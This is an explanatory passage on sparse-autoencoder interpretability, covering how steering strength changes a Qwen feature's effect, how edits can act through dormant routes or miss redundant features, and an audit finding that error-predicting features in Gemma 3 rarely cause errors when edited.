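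The strength of the steering can change the kind of effect as well as its size. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature of the small model Qwen3-1.7B that activated most strongly on disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity included such a disclaimer. Adding 1,000 times the feature's direction reduced this to zero, the opposite of what one would expect from the feature's label. At a strength of 500, about a third of the average length of the activation vectors, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent.

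It is unclear how common such switches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found no other coherent one among 50 Qwen features, but they think this is because the model's text had already broken down at the strengths where its style changed. Common checks for repetition and length missed much of this damage. In some cases they detected no breakdown even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal.

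### Dormant routes and redundant features

An edit can have exactly the predicted effect without showing how the network normally produces its output. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned in 2024 that an edit may act through a normally dormant route. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose activation vectors have three numbers and whose output is the sum of the second and third. Input A gives (2, 0, 1) and input B gives (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0.

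The first number differs between the inputs, but the network ignores it. The second could change the output, but it is zero for both inputs. The third produces the difference in output. Suppose we replace B's component along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 with A's. B becomes (1, 1, 0), and its output becomes 1, the same as A's. The edit looks successful even though it leaves the third number unchanged, because it uses the difference in the first number to change the second.

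Zero ablation would not expose the mistake. Suppose a feature uses v as both its encoder row and its decoder direction, with no bias. Its coefficient is √2 on A and 0 on B, so it distinguishes the inputs perfectly. Switching it off on A gives (1, −1, 1), whose output is 0. Switching the feature on produces A's output and switching it off removes that output, but the network never used this direction to tell A from B. Testing the numbers one at a time reveals the mistake. Copying only the first number from A to B has no effect, nor does copying only the second, which is zero for both, but copying only the third raises the output to 1.

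Training gives some protection against such features. The second number is always zero on these inputs, so a decoder direction that includes it would worsen the reconstruction. The protection is weaker if the number varies on other inputs or the feature mixes several concepts. Lamsiyah and colleagues don't claim that all trained autoencoders have this problem.

A network may use a feature and still produce the same output when that feature is switched off. Suppose the output is 1 if at least one of two features is active, and 0 otherwise. When both are active, switching off either one alone leaves the output at 1, but switching off both changes it to 0. An experimenter who tested the features only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

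Cho and colleagues found signs of such redundancy. They checked where a feature's word ranked among the tokens that the edited activation vector pointed towards. The rank number at most doubled for 96% to 98% of features in autoencoders from the LlamaScope collection, compared with 62% to 71% in autoencoders for Gemma 2 models. They attribute the difference mainly to how the autoencoders were trained. But the LlamaScope autoencoders were for Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model, so differences between the networks may also contribute.

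Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report that three Qwen features can substitute for one another. The model could still write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre after they subtracted any one of the features' directions, scaled by 500. When they subtracted all three at once, it filled its answers with placeholder text. A strict detector flagged 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they moved the vectors equally far in random directions, so the size of the edit alone doesn't explain the damage.

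Zero ablation removes only what a feature contributes, but this experiment subtracted each feature's direction. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen selected the three features because they were more active on introspective questions than on practical ones. If a feature was inactive on the recipe prompt, subtracting its direction added a negative component to the activation vector that the feature could never have supplied. The experiment shows that the model is sensitive to these directions, but it is weaker evidence that recipes depend on the features being active.

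### Predicting errors and causing them

A feature that is active mainly when a model makes mistakes might cause them, or it might track something that accompanies them, such as a difficult question. In an October 2026 audit, *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues tested this on two Gemma 3 models and eight multiple-choice datasets. They measured the model's preference by its margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the wrong answers.

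Features predicted errors to some extent. Classifiers that used up to 1,000 features at the last token of the prompt gave a wrongly answered question a higher error score than a correctly answered one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But many features depended on the format, such as the letter of the correct answer or the order of the options. Nourbakhsh and colleagues discarded features strongly linked to such details, then chose 55 whose directions appeared to favour particular answers.

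They edited these features one at a time, keeping the autoencoder's reconstruction error unchanged, on up to ten prompts where each feature was most active. They tried five edits on each prompt: setting the feature's coefficient to zero, setting it to its average, and raising it by three different amounts.

| Features and where they were edited | Edits | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Average size of change in margin |
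|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, question | 21,110 | 16 | 17 | 0.158 |
| Random, question | 15,150 | 1 | 9 | 0.135 |
| Selected, answer options | 20,170 | 19 | 19 | 0.216 |
| Random, answer options | 13,395 | 7 | 4 | 0.159 |
| Selected, last token | 2,500 | 2 | 9 | 0.154 |
| Random, last token | 9,950 | 18 | 22 | 0.237 |

The selected features changed the margin more than random features did in the question and the options, but less at the last token. They almost never changed the answer, and when they did, they made about as many correct answers wrong as they corrected. Their effects also changed direction across equivalent prompt formats and option orders.

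Nourbakhsh and colleagues report that editing the selected features in the question or options corrected 0.19% of wrong answers, compared with 0.06% for random features. The rates are nearly the same, however, when each pair of feature and prompt counts only once. Several versions of an edit often corrected the same answer, so the selected features' 35 corrections came from only 14 of 8,256 pairs (0.17%). Random features corrected answers in 8 of 5,709 pairs (0.14%).

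Editing features with large effects on the margin didn't improve accuracy either. The researchers adapted HalluSAE, an earlier method for finding features linked to false statements. Editing the features it found changed the margin at the last token by an average of 1.76, but 3,650 edits corrected only 5 answers and made 9 correct answers wrong. More than 95% of the features that HalluSAE's classifier used had failed the check for links to format and content.

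These results don't rule out that groups of features cause errors. The classifiers combined many features, while the edits changed one at a time, and redundancy could hide the effect of any single change. Information about errors also seems to be spread across many features, since classifiers built from random sets of active features did almost as well as HalluSAE's (76% against 78% on the same measure). The audit edited features only on prompts where they were active, so it did not test whether an error might come from a feature that should have been active but wasn't.
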